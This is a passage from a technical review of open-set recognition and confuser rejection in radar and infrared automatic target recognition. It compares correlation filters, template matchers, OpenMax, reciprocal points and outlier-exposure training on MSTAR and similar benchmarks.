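Yuan and Casasent (2005), in *A new SVM for distorted SAR object classification*, changed the training to handle rejection directly. They started with a support vector machine that learns one class at a time, making the accepted region as small as possible while still accepting a high share of that class's training images. An extended version also separates the classes from each other. They tested it on the three-class benchmark with two confusers, and later on all ten MSTAR classes with confusers and clutter.

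The ten-class test produced perfect scores against clutter, but Yuan and Casasent remarked that the clutter was not demanding. They also pointed out that scaling every chip to the same total energy, as many earlier algorithms did, makes clutter needlessly hard to reject. The scaling brightens a dim patch of grass until it has as much energy as a tank, which removes one of the clearest differences between them. Yuan and Casasent did not scale the energy.

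AdaptSAPS shows how much clutter can vary in difficulty. Wise and colleagues ran a standard first-stage detector over 100 MSTAR scenes without targets and collected about 1,160 chips that it flagged as possible targets. The easiest group has 120 chips of uniform natural ground, such as grass or forest canopy. The group they assigned to the "Hard Clutter" problem has 345 chips of isolated man-made objects, including small buildings and vehicles. Some of these would count as confusers in other papers, so a perfect clutter score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say what the chips contained.

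### Correlation filters and the choice of tuning images

A correlation filter is an array of numbers that the software slides across an image, multiplying and adding at each position. The output should have a sharp peak where the target is and low values elsewhere. If the peak is too low, the system rejects the image. An ordinary template responds well to only one view, so researchers developed distortion-invariant filters, which combine several views and produce the same peak height for each.

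Many filters meet that condition. The MINACE method (minimum noise and correlation energy) chooses one that responds weakly to noise and puts little energy outside the peak. *Automated synthesis of distortion-invariant filters* (Casasent and Patnaik, 2006) explains that a single parameter, c, controls the trade-off between tolerance of distortion and discrimination. A tolerant filter recognizes a T-72 at angles between its training views, but it also produces higher peaks for other vehicles.

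The choice of c therefore affects Pfa, and the images used to choose it determine what a confuser test can show. Patnaik and Casasent (2005) used a validation set of confuser and clutter images in *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data*, which they describe as the first work on distortion-invariant filters to address confuser rejection. They tested the filters on the three-class benchmark. Any vehicle type in the validation set is an in-library confuser, even though no image of it went into a filter. A low Pfa on such a type would show only that the filters could reject a vehicle their settings had been chosen to reject.

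Two years later, Patnaik and Casasent (2007) removed this help in *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data* by keeping all confuser, clutter and test images out of training and validation. The software chose c and the training views for each filter using only images of targets. This models an encounter with an unexpected vehicle much more closely, but it also means that the 2005 and 2007 false-alarm rates measure different things.

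In *Minace filter tests on the Comanche IR database*, Casasent and Patnaik (2007) applied the same restriction to infrared images and reported good rejection of both confusers and clutter. They also found that the ratio of the peak to the total correlation energy worked better than peak height. Doubling an image's brightness doubles the peak height but leaves the ratio unchanged, so a confuser does not score higher just because it is bright.

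The radar tests were also realistic in that Patnaik and Casasent did not give the software each vehicle's pose, or the direction it faced, because estimates of pose from radar images have large errors. The software had to try filters for many poses and take the best response, which gives a confuser more chances to resemble a target than if the pose were known.

### Adding models of confusers

The filters of 2005 used confuser images only for tuning. A developer can also store confuser models alongside target models and compare each chip with both. If the threshold on mean squared error is 0.35 and a chip differs from the nearest target template by 0.30, a matcher with only target templates accepts it. If the library also contains a truck template and the chip differs from that by only 0.12, the chip is more likely to show a truck, and the system can reject the chip.

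Zelnio and colleagues tested this idea on MSTAR with a matcher based on mean squared error. They also modeled the match scores, estimating how likely a score is for a target and for a confuser. The ratio of those likelihoods approximates the optimal ratio p(x)/u(x), with known confusers representing all unknown objects. The AUROC gain in the table comes from the confuser models, and the other gains come from combining confuser models with score models.

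| Measure | Target models only | With the added models |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Pd on targets, with Pfa on out-of-library confusers at 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Pfa on out-of-library confusers, with Pd at 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Error of the reported confidence (root mean square) | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The out-of-library rows are the most informative part of the study because they show that models of some confusers can help against others. At a Pfa of 0.1, the system found 25 more of every 100 targets when it had the confuser models. A plausible reason is that vehicles share features, so an unlisted truck may match a stored truck better than it matches any tank. The stored models would help little against a confuser that resembles none of them.

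The improvement looks less impressive for a user who needs a high detection rate. With Pd at 0.9, the original system accepted half of the out-of-library confusers, and the improved one still accepted more than a third.

These figures also suggest that the AUROC of 0.94 is too optimistic for unseen vehicles. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a Pd of 0.65 at a Pfa of 0.1 and a Pd of 0.9 at a Pfa of 0.35 both imply an AUROC of about 0.88. Most likely, in-library confusers, which the system had models of, raised the overall figure. Under the same assumption, the original system's out-of-library results imply an AUROC of roughly 0.77 to 0.82, so the added models improved performance on unseen types but did not raise it to 0.94.

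The last row concerns the system's confidence in its decisions. If the system reports 90 percent confidence for a group of chips and only 63 percent of them show targets, the error for that group is 0.27. Reducing the typical error to 0.09 makes the reported confidence far more useful to an analyst.

### Multinomial pattern matching

Sandia took the opposite approach and tried to make the target models better at rejection. In *Multinomial Pattern Matching for High Range Resolution Radar Profiles*, Koudelka, Richards and Koch argue that a model should describe what images of one target have in common. Such a model can classify an image as "target A" or "not target A".

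Their paper adapts the algorithm to one-dimensional radar profiles of moving vehicles, but Sandia first developed it to identify vehicles in SAR images, and the main steps are the same. The algorithm first ranks the pixels in the target area by brightness and divides them into equal groups. With four groups, the brightest quarter get the value 4 and the dimmest quarter get 1. This keeps the pattern of bright and dim places, which is more stable than the exact brightness, since that changes sharply when the vehicle turns slightly. *Multinomial pattern matching revisited* (2015) gives the same reason for the step and mentions a simpler version with two groups.

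For each pixel k, the algorithm then records P_k,m, the share of training images in which the pixel fell into brightness group m. Richards gives ten images per template as a rule of thumb. The penalty for finding the pixel in group m is

t_k,m = [(1 - P_k,m)² - μ_k] / s_k

where μ_k and s_k are the estimated mean and standard deviation of (1 - P_k,m)² for images of the target. The algorithm adds a small count to every group before making these two estimates, so that a group that never occurred in ten images does not count as impossible.

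Suppose a pixel was in the brightest group in eight of ten training images and in the next-brightest group in the other two. With 1 added to each group's count, the penalties are as follows.

| Brightness group | Share of training images | Penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (dimmest) | 0.0 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 4 (brightest) | 0.8 | -0.71 |

Any single pixel has a limited effect on the match. If something covers the corner that usually produces this bright point, the pixel contributes 1.87 no matter how dark it becomes, whereas under mean squared error its contribution would grow with the square of the difference.

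The match score combines the penalties of all K pixels:

Z = (1/√K) Σ t_k,q(k)

where q(k) is the brightness group of pixel k in the new image. For images of the right target, the penalties average about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. If the pixels vary independently, Z then follows a standard normal distribution, and a developer who accepts scores up to 1.64 should get a Pd of about 0.95 for that template.

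The calculation does not give a Pfa. Koudelka and colleagues note that the penalties for other vehicles have unknown statistics, although their average is generally well above zero. With a 400-pixel template, a confuser whose penalties average 0.25 has an average Z of 5, and the system almost always rejects it. If the penalties average 0.05, Z averages only 1, and the system accepts about 74 percent of the confuser's images, assuming Z has the same spread as for targets.

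The Pd is also only approximate, because neighboring pixels tend to brighten together and Sandia usually builds its templates from simulated images, which do not match real ones exactly. Richards therefore shifts and rescales each template's scores after checking them against validation images. In his illustration of the problem, the same threshold gives one template a Pd of 0.95 and a Pfa of 0.40, and another a Pd of 0.10 and a Pfa of 0.01.

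Richards used this algorithm in his 2020 test on SAMPLE and got a Pd of 0.516 and a Pfa of 0.092 for the ZSU-23-4, which had no template. He built separate templates for every five degrees of azimuth between 10 and 80 degrees, and the software compared each chip with all four targets at every pose within 20 degrees of the true one. The test apparently included the measured chips used to adjust the templates.

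The software assigned the same target name to nearly all the ZSU-23-4 chips it wrongly accepted. One would expect this if a confuser resembles some targets in the library much more than others.

At nearly the same Pfa, the matcher of Zelnio and colleagues had found 40 percent of targets without added models and 65 percent with them. The comparison is loose because the target lists, confusers and training images all differed, and Richards had the harder task of learning from simulations. Still, each system missed between a third and three-fifths of its targets when set to hold false alarms on an unseen vehicle type to about one in ten. Sun and colleagues reported a closed-set result of 99.6 percent on similar images.

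A larger library would make the tradeoff harder, because every added target gives a confuser another chance to match something. The Sandia demonstrator of 2021, which also used multinomial pattern matching, had 34 target types instead of four. If each group of four targets independently had a 9.2 percent chance of accepting a ZSU-23-4 chip, a library of 34 would accept about 56 percent of them. The real increase should be smaller, because a chip that fits one tank poorly will probably fit another poorly. A developer could also tighten the threshold, but the system would then miss more targets. Bray and Erteza report that Sandia's identifier needs no real images for training, so a developer could instead add templates for likely confusers from computer models of the vehicles, without flying a radar over each one.

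## Neural networks tested on withheld vehicle classes

Templates and correlation filters work more or less directly on a chip's pixels. A neural network instead passes the chip through layers of learned filters that reduce it to a list of numbers, called features. A last layer then turns the features into one output per known class. Ordinary training tunes these layers to tell the known classes apart, so any ability to reject other vehicles is a by-product unless the developer adds to the outputs or changes the training for that purpose.

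Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition*, generated artificial classes for training, with soft labels that spread the probability over several classes, and scored how reliable each decision was. Zelnio and Pavy (2019), in *Open set SAR target classification*, combined a network with a support vector method called SV-means. Methods like these suit a developer who has no images of real unknown objects.

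### The withheld-class test

Researchers usually test such methods by leaving some of the ten MSTAR types out of training. In *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) used a common split, training on seven types (2S1, BRDM-2, BTR-60, D7, T-62, ZIL-131 and ZSU-23-4) and withholding the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72. Their test mixed 1,838 chips of the known types with 587 of the withheld ones. The split looks demanding because the withheld BTR-70 and T-72 have close relatives among the known types.

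Openness measures how many of the test classes are unknown. Xiao and colleagues define it as

Openness = 1 - √[2·C_train / (C_train + C_test)]

where C_train is the number of classes in training and C_test the number in the test. It is 0 when the two are equal, 0.09 for seven known types out of ten, and 0.32 for three out of ten. The formula varies between papers. The openness values in *SphOR* (2025), which covers everyday photographs, match 1 - √(C_train / C_test), and that version gives 0.16 and 0.45 for the same two MSTAR splits.

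Openness depends on the number of classes, not on what they look like, so fifty unknown classes that look nothing like the known ones can be easier to reject than four that resemble them. The method in *SphOR* reached an AUROC of 0.945 on a benchmark with an openness of 22.5 percent and 0.972 on another with 72.7 percent.

### Softmax and logit scores

The simplest rejection rules use outputs that the network already has. The last layer computes a number z_k for each known class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

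p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax score is the largest p_k. It approximates the largest posterior, so it shares the weakness of Chow's rule, which is that it reflects only the differences between classes. Logits of 12, 4 and 4 give the same score, 0.9993, as logits of 3, -5 and -5.

The maximum logit score is the largest z_k itself, which is 12 in the first case and 3 in the second. It works better if unfamiliar vehicles produce weak features. A confuser that shares a prominent feature with a target can still get a large logit.

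### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2016, adds an output for "unknown". Giusti, Ghio and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images*, set out the procedure for radar:

1. For each known class, average the output vectors of its training images to get a class mean.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances.
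3. For a new image, measure the distance to every class mean. The fitted curve converts each distance into a number w_k between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the image is extremely far away for a member of class k.
4. Rank the classes by output and reduce the top α of them to z_k(1 - r_k·w_k). The factor r_k is 1 for the highest output and falls in equal steps down the ranking.
5. Add up everything that step 4 removed. The total is the output for "unknown".
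6. Apply softmax to all the outputs, including the new one, and reject the image if "unknown" comes out highest.

Giusti and colleagues use two images to illustrate the outputs of a network trained on eight vehicle classes from the SAMPLE dataset. The table omits four classes whose outputs were small or negative.

| | BTR-70 | M2 | M35 | T-72 | Unknown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First image, network output | 22.4 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 2.0 | none |
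| First image, after OpenMax | 22.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Second image, network output | 16.2 | 21.0 | 2.7 | 11.8 | none |
| Second image, after OpenMax | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 39.9 |

The first image lies 5.5 units from the BTR-70 mean, which is normal for a BTR-70, so OpenMax leaves the BTR-70 output unchanged. The second lies about 20 units from the means of both the M2 and the BTR-70, far outside the usual range, so OpenMax removes nearly all of both outputs and rejects the image. Plain softmax would classify it as an M2 with 99 percent confidence.

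The first image also shows a flaw in OpenMax. Nothing about the image is unusual, yet "unknown" scores 14.2 because OpenMax removes the M2 and M35 outputs and adds them to the new class. In a network with more large positive outputs, "unknown" could outscore the correct class. Negative outputs lower the "unknown" total instead. The first image's ZSU-23-4 output rose from -11.2 to -8.4, which reduced the total by 2.8. Enough of these reductions can make OpenMax accept an object it should reject.

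A developer can limit both errors through α, but Giusti and colleagues object that choosing α well takes prior knowledge. The developer must make a similar choice about how many distances to use in the Weibull fit. Giusti and colleagues' version of OpenMax uses all the distances and compares the image's similarity to each class with the similarities among the training classes. They tested it with the 2S1 and BMP-2 as the withheld types. *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images with a rejection option* (Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) also modifies OpenMax to work without information about the unknowns, and tests the result on MSTAR.

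### Reciprocal points and Gaussian mixtures

Reciprocal point learning changes the training itself. Many classifiers represent each class by a typical example and assign an image to the nearest one. Xiao and colleagues instead give each class k a learned point P_k that represents everything outside the class, and an image is more likely to belong to class k the farther it lies from P_k. With f(x) for the m features of chip x, the distance and the class probability are

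d_k = ‖f(x) - P_k‖² / m - f(x)·P_k

p_k = exp(γ·d_k) / Σ exp(γ·d_j)

where γ is a scaling constant. Training on this probability pushes the known classes toward the edge of the feature space. A second term in the training loss keeps them from drifting outward forever, by penalizing a chip of class k when ‖f(x) - P_k‖² / m exceeds a learned radius R. In use, the system picks the class with the largest d_k and rejects the chip if that distance is below R. Known chips can clear R despite the penalty, because the second term of d_k adds to the distance when f(x) and P_k point in opposite directions.

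The method relies on unknown vehicles ending up in the middle, near the reciprocal points. Training does not force them there, since the network never processes an unknown vehicle during training, but some evidence suggests that they tend to end up there. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, plotted the features of an ordinary MSTAR network and found the known types around the edge and the withheld ones spread through the center, with some overlap. Flynn and colleagues mention that Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio also applied an adversarial version of reciprocal points to radar.

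Gaussian mixtures leave the training alone and model where known vehicles fall in feature space. The developer describes the density of the training features as a weighted sum of bell curves,

p(f) = Σ w_j·N(f; μ_j, Σ_j)

and rejects a chip whose density is low. Flynn and colleagues cite Hill (2024), who applied such mixtures to SAMPLE+. Hill compared several amounts of feature compression and beat the baseline by more than 10 percentage points without using unknown objects in training. Compression matters because a bell curve in many dimensions has many parameters. For 50 features, the size of the last layer but one in the network of Giusti and colleagues, the matrix Σ_j alone contains 1,275 separate numbers, and their training set had at most 122 chips per vehicle.

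### Results on the usual splits

Xiao and colleagues reported the share of all test chips that each system handled correctly, either by naming a known vehicle or by rejecting a withheld one. On the split with seven known types, reciprocal points scored 89.0 percent, the maximum logit score 86.7 percent and OpenMax 73.7 percent. When they varied the number of known types between three and seven, their own method's scores stayed fairly steady while the other methods' scores fluctuated.

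A network that rejects nothing could score slightly more than OpenMax on this test. Known vehicles make up 76 percent of it, so a network that named 99 percent of them correctly and accepted every withheld vehicle would score 75 percent. Pfa can't be determined from the 89.0 percent score, which corresponds to about 267 errors. If all of them were accepted unknowns, Pfa would be about 0.45. It is unclear how much the reciprocal points contributed, because the system also had a new first layer, with filters that Xiao and colleagues calculated from a model of radar scattering.

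*An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reported far better results on a more open split, with the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as the known types and the other seven withheld. During training, the method repeatedly treats a few of the known types as unknown. It reached a Pd of 0.997 at a Pfa of 0.004, compared with 0.749 and 0.207 for OpenMax. Taken at face value, these results would nearly solve the problem and far surpass those of the earlier template matchers.

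### Withholding different vehicles

There are 120 ways to withhold three of ten types, and most papers report one or a few. Lee and Kim tried five splits with different numbers of withheld types, each time training on a quarter of the usual chips. They compared OpenMax with three scores based on features. The first, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a chip lies from a class mean relative to the spread of the class, much like a Gaussian mixture with one Gaussian per class. The second, ViM, measures how much of a chip's feature vector falls outside the main directions in which the training features vary. The third is the distance to the nearest training chips. The openness column uses the formula of Xiao and colleagues, and the other columns give AUROC.

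| Withheld types | Openness | OpenMax | Mahalanobis | ViM | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| All except 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

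The ranking depends on which types are withheld. Mahalanobis distance came first in the top row. It came last in the second row, which swaps the known and withheld types, and did slightly worse than chance there. Maximum softmax also separated the two groups well in the first split and poorly in the second. A paper that used only the first split could reasonably have recommended Mahalanobis distance. Still, the nearest-neighbor score came first in the other four splits, so the ranking isn't arbitrary.

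The first three rows have the same openness but very different results, and every method scored best on the most open split. This last result may be partly an artifact, because Lee and Kim list 573 test chips for the 2S1, which equals the usual 274 test chips plus the usual 299 training chips. If chips from the training angle got into the test, they would have made the 2S1 easier to recognize, and the 2S1 supplies 40 percent of the known test chips in the most open split.

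### Visible-light and infrared images

In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem with camera images, using the DSIAC collection of visible-light and infrared images of eight vehicle types. Six are military (2S3, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-70, T-72 and ZSU-23), and the other two are a pickup and a sport vehicle. The researchers chose five types at random as the known classes, withheld the other three, and averaged the results over three such draws.

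Their method adds a yes-or-no classifier for each known type. The main network picks the most likely type, and the classifier for that type decides whether to accept the image. Each training image updates only two of these classifiers, the one for its own type and whichever other one comes closest to accepting it by mistake. Updating all of them would make every classifier too likely to reject images, because it would see so many negative examples. The table gives AUROC for visible light before the slash and for infrared after it.

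| Distance to vehicle | Softmax | OpenMax | Added classifiers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 m | 0.961 / 0.943 | 0.947 / 0.939 | 0.986 / 0.963 |
| 2,000 m | 0.894 / 0.949 | 0.900 / 0.934 | 0.933 / 0.962 |
| 3,000 m | 0.897 / 0.861 | 0.916 / 0.870 | 0.920 / 0.875 |
| All three combined | 0.947 / 0.920 | 0.939 / 0.908 | 0.949 / 0.929 |

Rejection generally gets harder with distance, as the vehicle covers fewer pixels. The added classifiers help at 1,000 meters. On the combined images, their advantage over plain softmax is 0.002 in visible light and 0.009 in infrared, which is smaller than the standard deviations of their results (0.014 and 0.023), so the test can't establish an improvement there. At 3,000 meters the standard deviations rise to 0.073 and 0.086. Some draws were evidently much harder than others, but the averages don't show which vehicles were hard to reject, or whether civilian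 vehicles were easier to reject than military ones.

Safaei and colleagues also measured each system's accuracy over six possible answers, the five class names and "unknown". On the combined images, their method was more accurate than softmax by 5.2 points in visible light and 8.3 points in infrared. The AUROCs were almost equal, so much of that gap probably comes from differences in the systems' thresholds. Safaei and colleagues report a threshold of 0.9 for their own method but don't report thresholds for the others.

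### Where the threshold comes from

Whether a comparison at a fixed threshold is fair depends on how the researchers chose the threshold. Wang and colleagues compared their method with five others, whose thresholds they set at values from 0.0001 to 0.50 without explaining how they chose them. Lee and Kim say that researchers typically tune the threshold beforehand on a few test samples, and that it becomes less accurate as new kinds of unknown appear. A Pfa measured on the unknowns used for tuning is weak evidence of the Pfa on other vehicles.

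*Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), on recognizing individual radio transmitters, reports separately two Pfa values that papers often conflate. The first is measured at the threshold that accepts 90 percent of the known test samples, and the second at a threshold fixed beforehand on known validation samples. Neither threshold is set using unknowns, but only the second is available to someone deploying the system.

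Lee and Kim's results show that AUROC can stay high when a threshold set in advance performs badly. They set each class's threshold at the most extreme score among its training chips. With the full training set and the five types in the first row of their table withheld, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.93. A threshold that accepted 95 percent of the known test chips would have had a Pfa of 0.34, but the threshold set in advance accepted 99 percent of the known chips and 91 percent of the withheld ones. With a tenth of the training chips, the same rule accepted only 2 percent of the known chips and none of the withheld ones. AUROC fell only to 0.85, even though the system now rejected nearly all known targets.

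Researchers disagree about whether to score the threshold at all. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) reports results at the threshold that best balances correct naming and rejection on a validation set. This is closer to actual use, but it requires unknown objects in the validation set, and the balance depends on the proportions of known and unknown samples in the test. *SmoothOperator* omits this measure, arguing that a validation threshold has no real connection to the boundary between known and unknown classes in the test. It reports the rate of correct naming at a Pfa of 5 percent instead. The objection is reasonable when comparing two networks, but an armed force has to set a threshold before it meets the unknown vehicles, so its tests also need to measure the mismatch.

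Calibration can help with known vehicle classes. *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) describes a system that returns a set of possible labels, which misses the true one at a chosen error rate. This makes Pd more dependable, but the set cannot include the true label of a truck outside the library.

### One radar, two test sites

All the MSTAR chips come from the same radar, so a withheld vehicle differs from the known ones only in ways that this radar records. But Ramirez and colleagues list the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 as collected at Redstone Arsenal in 1995, and the 2S1, BRDM-2, D7, T-62, ZIL-131 and ZSU-23-4 at Eglin Air Force Base in 1996. They warn that the separate collections may skew results.

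The usual splits between known and withheld types closely follow this division. In Xiao and colleagues' split, six of the seven known types come from Eglin and at least two of the three withheld types come from Redstone. Wang and colleagues' split is the reverse, with at least two of the three known types from Redstone and six of the seven withheld types from Eglin. Shaya showed that the ground around a vehicle can reveal its type, so a network could reject many withheld vehicles because the ground is unfamiliar. This may partly explain the very low Pfa that Wang and colleagues reported.

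In the field this cue would fail, because targets and confusers would stand on the same unfamiliar ground. A network that relied on it would reject the targets too, or accept everything if the ground resembled its training site. One simple check would be to blank the ground in every chip, as Shaya did, and rerun the withheld-class test. Another would be to take both known and withheld types from Eglin only, which leaves six types. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the newer data set with civilian vehicles, argues more broadly that results on MSTAR cannot show that recognition is solved, because the data were collected under ideal conditions.

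### Do better classifiers reject better?

Xiao and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Vaze, Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman that found a significant correlation between a network's closed-set accuracy and its ability to reject unknown classes, and they report the same pattern on MSTAR. This is plausible because a network needs detailed features to separate similar vehicles well, and those features may also differ for a vehicle it was not trained on. If closed-set accuracy predicted rejection, developers could rely on the easier closed-set test.

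Some evidence suggests that the quality of the underlying network matters more than a refined score. *SphOR* lists two results from different papers under the name of the maximum logit score, with AUROCs of 0.677 and 0.936 on the same photographs. The method proposed in *SphOR* reached 0.945, only 0.009 above the better of the two. Lee and Kim found that more training data also helped. As they went from 90 training chips to 1,784, the AUROC of OpenMax rose from 0.55 to 0.85 and that of the nearest-neighbor score from 0.60 to 0.95.

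Part of the reported correlation, however, comes from the metrics. The open-set classification rate plots the share of known objects that a system both accepts and names correctly against Pfa. When the system accepts everything, that share equals closed-set accuracy, and it can only fall as the threshold tightens. As *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* notes, closed-set accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the area under this curve. Two networks that separate known from unknown vehicles perfectly, but name 99 and 80 percent of the known ones correctly, would score 0.99 and 0.80. The MSTAR correlation of Xiao and colleagues has a similar problem because it uses overall accuracy and a related measure, which both reward correct naming. AUROC would be a cleaner test because it does not depend on naming.

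The benefit may also stop at vehicles that resemble the known ones. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) tested a classifier for seven MSTAR types against several kinds of unknown objects. More training examples made it much better at detecting withheld MSTAR vehicles but hardly changed its detection of the other kinds. The basic version of the network had the most trouble rejecting the objects least like the targets, but training with outliers almost eliminated this weakness. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, found that on SAMPLE and MSTAR, a score for how unusual an image is did not reliably indicate whether the network would classify it correctly.

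Lee and Kim's table shows that methods with the same closed-set accuracy can differ widely in how well they detect unknown vehicles. All four of their scores work on an already trained network and leave its closed-set accuracy unchanged, but with the 2S1, BMP-2 and BTR-70 withheld, AUROC ranged from 0.46 for Mahalanobis distance to 0.91 for nearest neighbors.

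## Networks trained with examples of unknown objects

Developers cannot collect images of every confuser, but they usually have images of some non-targets, such as ships, simulated trucks or vehicles from another program. Zelnio, Ross and Bryant found that stored models of some confusers help a template matcher reject others. A neural network can train on these non-target images. Sisti and Bennette (2022) justify this approach in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition* by explaining that features that separate known from unknown objects are hard to find, so a network often has to learn them, and it can do so from examples outside the known classes.

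The simplest method adds an output for "none of these" and treats the non-targets as one more class. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, object that this forces the features of all unknown objects into a single region. A tank outside the known classes has much more in common with a T-72 than with a bus, yet the network has to group it with the bus. Newer methods keep only the outputs for known classes and train the network to respond weakly to everything else or to favor no class.

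### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a network to name known objects and to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it processes an outlier, meaning a training image of something else. The loss is

L = E_known[-log f_y(x)] + λ·E_outlier[-(1/C) Σ log f_c(x')]

where f_c is the probability that the network assigns to class c, y is the correct class, C is the number of known classes and λ sets the weight of the outliers (0.5 in the experiments with images). With ten classes, the second term is smallest, at 2.30, when every class gets a probability of 0.1. If the network gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest evenly, the term rises to 6.12. In use, the system thresholds the maximum softmax score.

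It is possible to work out what a network would learn if it minimized this loss perfectly. Let p(x) be the density of known objects, o(x) the density of the training outliers and P(c | x) the posterior for class c among known objects. The best output is then

f_c(x) = [p(x)·P(c | x) + λ·o(x)/C] / [p(x) + λ·o(x)]

Suppose that λ is 0.5, there are ten classes and the posterior for one of them is practically 1. Where outliers are as common as known objects, the network should give that class a probability of 0.70. Where outliers are 20 times as common, the probability should fall to 0.18. This corrects the main fault of Chow's rule, because the output now depends on how common known objects are at x as well as on which class is most likely. However, the formula contains o(x), the density of the outliers in training, while the best rejection rule requires u(x), the density of the unknown objects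 the system will meet. Where both p(x) and o(x) are practically zero, no training image constrains the output, so it depends on how the network generalizes.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on photographs. For the smaller images, they took outliers from a collection of 80 million web pictures, after removing any that also appeared in the known data. They then tested the networks on kinds of image that were in neither set. The table averages the results over those kinds.

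| Known images | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, with outliers | Pd at Pfa 0.05, no outliers | Pd at Pfa 0.05, with outliers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| House numbers, 10 digits | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 object types | 0.893 | 0.978 | 0.651 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 object types | 0.731 | 0.879 | 0.373 | 0.615 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 object types | 0.649 | 0.922 | 0.337 | 0.860 |

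The choice of outliers strongly affected the results. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to known images, the network quickly learned to recognize the noise but became no better at detecting anything else. The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. For a network trained to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 types, increasing the number of outlier types from 10 to 30 raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 78.5 to 85.1 percent, but further types added almost nothing. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web pictures hardly reduced performance.

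Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, adapted the method to radar and made the outliers harder. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, calculated to push a network toward a wrong answer. In adversarial outlier exposure, the network learns to spread its probability evenly even on perturbed outliers:

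L = E_known[-log f_y(x)] + λ·E_outlier[max over small δ of -(1/C) Σ log f_c(x' + δ)]

Perturbing each outlier trains the network to be uncertain about a small neighborhood of images around it. On SAMPLE, this nearly doubled detection of unknowns over the baseline in some important settings, and it worked especially well when the network trained only on simulated images. However, the perturbations are small, so they are unlikely to make a ship resemble an armored vehicle.

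Uniform labels may not be the best training target for outliers. An unlisted truck looks more like a ZIL-131 than like a tank, but uniform labels train the network to give both classes the same probability. *AOE* (2026) proposes recalibrated labels instead.

### The entropic open-set and Objectosphere losses

Dhamija and colleagues arrived independently at almost the same loss. Their entropic open-set loss is the usual classification loss for known objects, and for outliers it is the same average of -log f_c over the classes. They went further by examining the features that feed the last layer. They had noticed that unknown objects tend to produce weaker features than known ones, and they designed a second loss, Objectosphere, to exaggerate the difference. With F(x) for the feature vector and J_E for the entropic loss, it is

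J = J_E + λ·max(ξ - ‖F(x)‖, 0)² for a known object

J = J_E + λ·‖F(x)‖² for an outlier

The extra term pushes the feature vectors of known objects to a length of at least ξ and those of outliers toward zero. If the last layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero, so the probabilities are equal. The entropic loss alone doesn't guarantee short feature vectors, because a long one can also produce equal logits if it points in a direction that doesn't affect them. A small change to such a vector could make the network confident.

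In an experiment with handwritten digits as the known classes, the average feature length after ordinary training was 95 for known images and 32 for unknown ones. With Objectosphere, the averages were 77 and 2. The next table gives the share of known objects that a system accepted and named correctly at a Pfa of 0.01. In the first two rows, the known objects are digits and the training outliers are handwritten letters. In the last two, the known objects are from the ten CIFAR-10 classes and the training outliers are from half of the CIFAR-100 classes.

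| Unknown objects in the test | No outliers | "None of these" class | Entropic | Objectosphere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Characters in Devanagari script | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Photographs | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The other half of CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| House numbers | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

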